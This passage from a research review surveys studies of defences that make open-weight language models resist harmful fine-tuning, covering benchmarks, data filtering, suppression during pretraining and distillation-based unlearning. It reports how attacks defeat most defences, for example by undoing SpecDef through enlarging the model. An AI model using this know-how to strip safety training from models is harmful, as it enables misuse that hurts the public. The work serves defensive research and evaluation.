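Harmfulness ended above its starting level in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. The defences were not uniformly weak, though, as the smallest rise was 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness ended between 0.515 and 0.527 in the six defended models and at 0.528 in the undefended one.

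The results varied more on the other models. These runs all used the highest learning rate, and ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

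VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, as its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 for ability, and the defence lowered that score by more than a third before any attack, a loss few developers would accept in a model they release.

The other rows show why harmfulness alone is not enough to judge a defence. After the attack, Qwen3 defended with VAA was hardly better than guessing, so it was of little use to an attacker, although VAA was not designed to do this. CTRAP was designed to do this, by training the model to produce an error message after a simulated attack. But when Zephyr was defended with CTRAP, the attacker still got a harmful model that kept most of its ability.

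Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay harmful training. The delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose over the same range of training as in the undefended model. They recommend plotting harmfulness and ability throughout an attack, next to the same curves for an undefended model, because a short test can miss a later failure.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of model, defence and learning rate only once, with one random seed, and used the same dataset and loss for every attack. They also used the ability questions to help choose the settings for four of the defences. They did not measure how far the weights moved, so the results fit their explanation but do not establish it. They tested no method that removes harmful information. They cite an earlier study in which changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, overturned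 the original results for RepNoise and TAR.

### TamperBench: many attacks on many models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of attack rather than its length. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the most damaging settings, but counted only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This rule excludes broken models like the attacked Qwen3 above.

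For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. The 72-run study used the same scale but different prompts and attacks, so its scores are not comparable with these. Reporting the most harmful result from many attempts gives a high figure, but an attacker can also try many attacks and keep the most effective one. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones.

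Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR made the most notable improvement, lowering worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76, but it cut the knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Wrongly formatted answers account for 0.08 of that 0.27 drop, and wrong answers account for the rest.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They also tried a much weaker attack that used little training and very little harmful data. Tuning Booster's settings against this attack cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every tuned and untuned defence in that comparison left harmfulness at 0.82 or more.

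Such a defence could therefore still help when someone accidentally trains a model on data with a few harmful examples, but it offers little protection against someone who wants a harmful model.

### Why slowing harmful training has a limited effect

A better method might make harmful training too slow for anyone to finish. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examine this idea mathematically in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants. It also grows with the largest curvature of the loss, because higher curvature requires shorter steps to keep training from diverging.

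Suppose the curvature is 1 in the direction the attacker needs and 10 in the steepest direction. A step size of 0.1 is stable, and the remaining distance halves in about 7 steps. If the steepest curvature is 10,000, the step size has to fall to about 0.0001, and halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps.

SpecDef rewrites a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but the curvature of the loss is far higher. It takes seconds to apply, and it changed the model's scores on standard tests by at most one point. With a strong enough setting, ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B diverged at every learning rate tested.

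However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. If the defence raises the scale of certain weights to M, the attacker can build an equivalent model, about k times as large, that needs a scale of only the k-th root of M. For M = 1,000,000, tripling the size of the model brings the scale down to 100. If the developer raises M further, the model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. In one experiment on a small model, undoing the defence required making the model roughly four to ten times as large.

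They therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. Slowing training can prevent accidental damage, and the extra cost may deter attackers with few resources, but it does not guarantee protection against determined ones.

Under standard assumptions about the network, the theorem covers any method that raises the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues argue less formally for setting aside the other quantity, distance. They point out that fine-tuning usually starts close to a solution because the model has already learned most of what it needs. A model that has never learned the subject may start much further away.

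### Filtering the pretraining data

Language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives this as a reason to leave unsafe material out of the pretraining data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, whereas after unlearning the attacker may only need to restore the model's access to what it had already learned.

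O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering pretraining data for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using the WMDP questions as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their filter has two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list, and it flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

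Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. The best methods applied after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly defeated Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

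Rosati and colleagues included a filtered model in their own relearning tests and found a much smaller advantage. At the fastest setting, the filtered model reached 60% on the WMDP biology questions after about 126 steps. Models defended after pretraining took about 20 to 70 steps, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B took 10.

Part of the difference may come from the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so a model can improve its score by learning such shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Their result is therefore better evidence about what a model knows, but it does not establish that the 10,000-step figure holds for every attack.

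They also report several drawbacks:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences resisted fine-tuning together with supplied information.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It works less well for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests.
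- The filter also removes harmless documents, and a developer has to apply it before pretraining, so it cannot repair an existing model.

Training on deliberately false documents about the subject did not help. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned even from false text to recognise the kind of answer that scores well on the test.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material may require rarer expertise.

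Data filtering also works selectively in protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

### Missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject won't necessarily take a long time to learn it.

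A case with one weight shows why. Suppose a network computes a feature φ that is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and its output is wφ. If w is 0, the output is 0 for true and false statements alike. The attacker trains on the loss (wφ − y)²/2, where y is the correct label, also 1 or −1. The gradient at w = 0 is −1 for every statement, so a single step of size 1 moves w to 1 and makes every answer correct. One step is enough because the rest of the network already computes the feature. Similarly, a model trained on filtered data might learn from harmless biology texts much of what it needs to learn the dangerous part quickly.

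Two models with identical outputs can also learn at different speeds if their weights differ. Rosati and colleagues changed the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs. After they changed the filtered model's weights, it learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model in the same number of steps. Changing the unfiltered model's weights instead made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

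They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, which goes beyond their evidence. Their tests were short, used plain gradient descent, and had three runs per model. On questions held out from training, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered model, though that gap is uncertain with so few runs. Their main comparison also sets a rewritten filtered model against an unfiltered one in its original form. An attacker would use the fastest version available, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each.

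The proof itself is sound. In practice, it means that a relearning time measured on one version of the weights is not a lower bound, because an equivalent version may learn faster.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They remove medical documents, a harmless test topic, and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The ordinary steps repair most of the damage that gradient ascent usually does.

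To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss on new medical papers. The table gives the number in millions:

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

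The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. RMU added little at any size. The loss on general text was nearly the same as without filtering, but performance on biology, the closest subject the model was meant to keep, fell more than with filtering alone.

Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. Filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two studies used models of different sizes and tested recovery differently, so a claim of resistance depends heavily on how recovery is defined.

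The advantage also shrank in longer attacks. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models kept an advantage over models trained with document filtering, but ended up equal to models trained on data with individual medical words removed.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also keep the teacher's unwanted abilities from passing to the student.

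They first tested whether the right behaviour is enough. One small model had learned English and Korean, and another, the teacher, had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the teacher in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a student with random starting weights to match the same teacher.

All three models behaved alike until Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean. The formerly bilingual model then recovered quickly, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the teacher. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted ability, gave the same pattern. Unlearning methods that change only a model's outputs can therefore succeed completely when judged by those outputs and still leave the ability in the weights.

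A developer does not normally have a teacher that never learned the subject. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the unlearned model into a fresh student. The student relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU removed less of the unwanted ability than the best alternative and did more damage to the model's other abilities, and its student resisted relearning less.

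Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs the copy by distillation. The starting weights of the student are

(1 − α)·θ + αβ·N

where θ is now the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a common setting in their tests, the student keeps 40% of each weight and adds a little noise. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer.

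At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. A developer who already plans to distil a model could add an unlearning step beforehand with little extra compute.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. The language experiments used networks with 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and usefulness similarly. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining used.

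Even a perfect repair would only make the model about as resistant as one trained on filtered data. Anyone with suitable training material could still teach it the missing subject.
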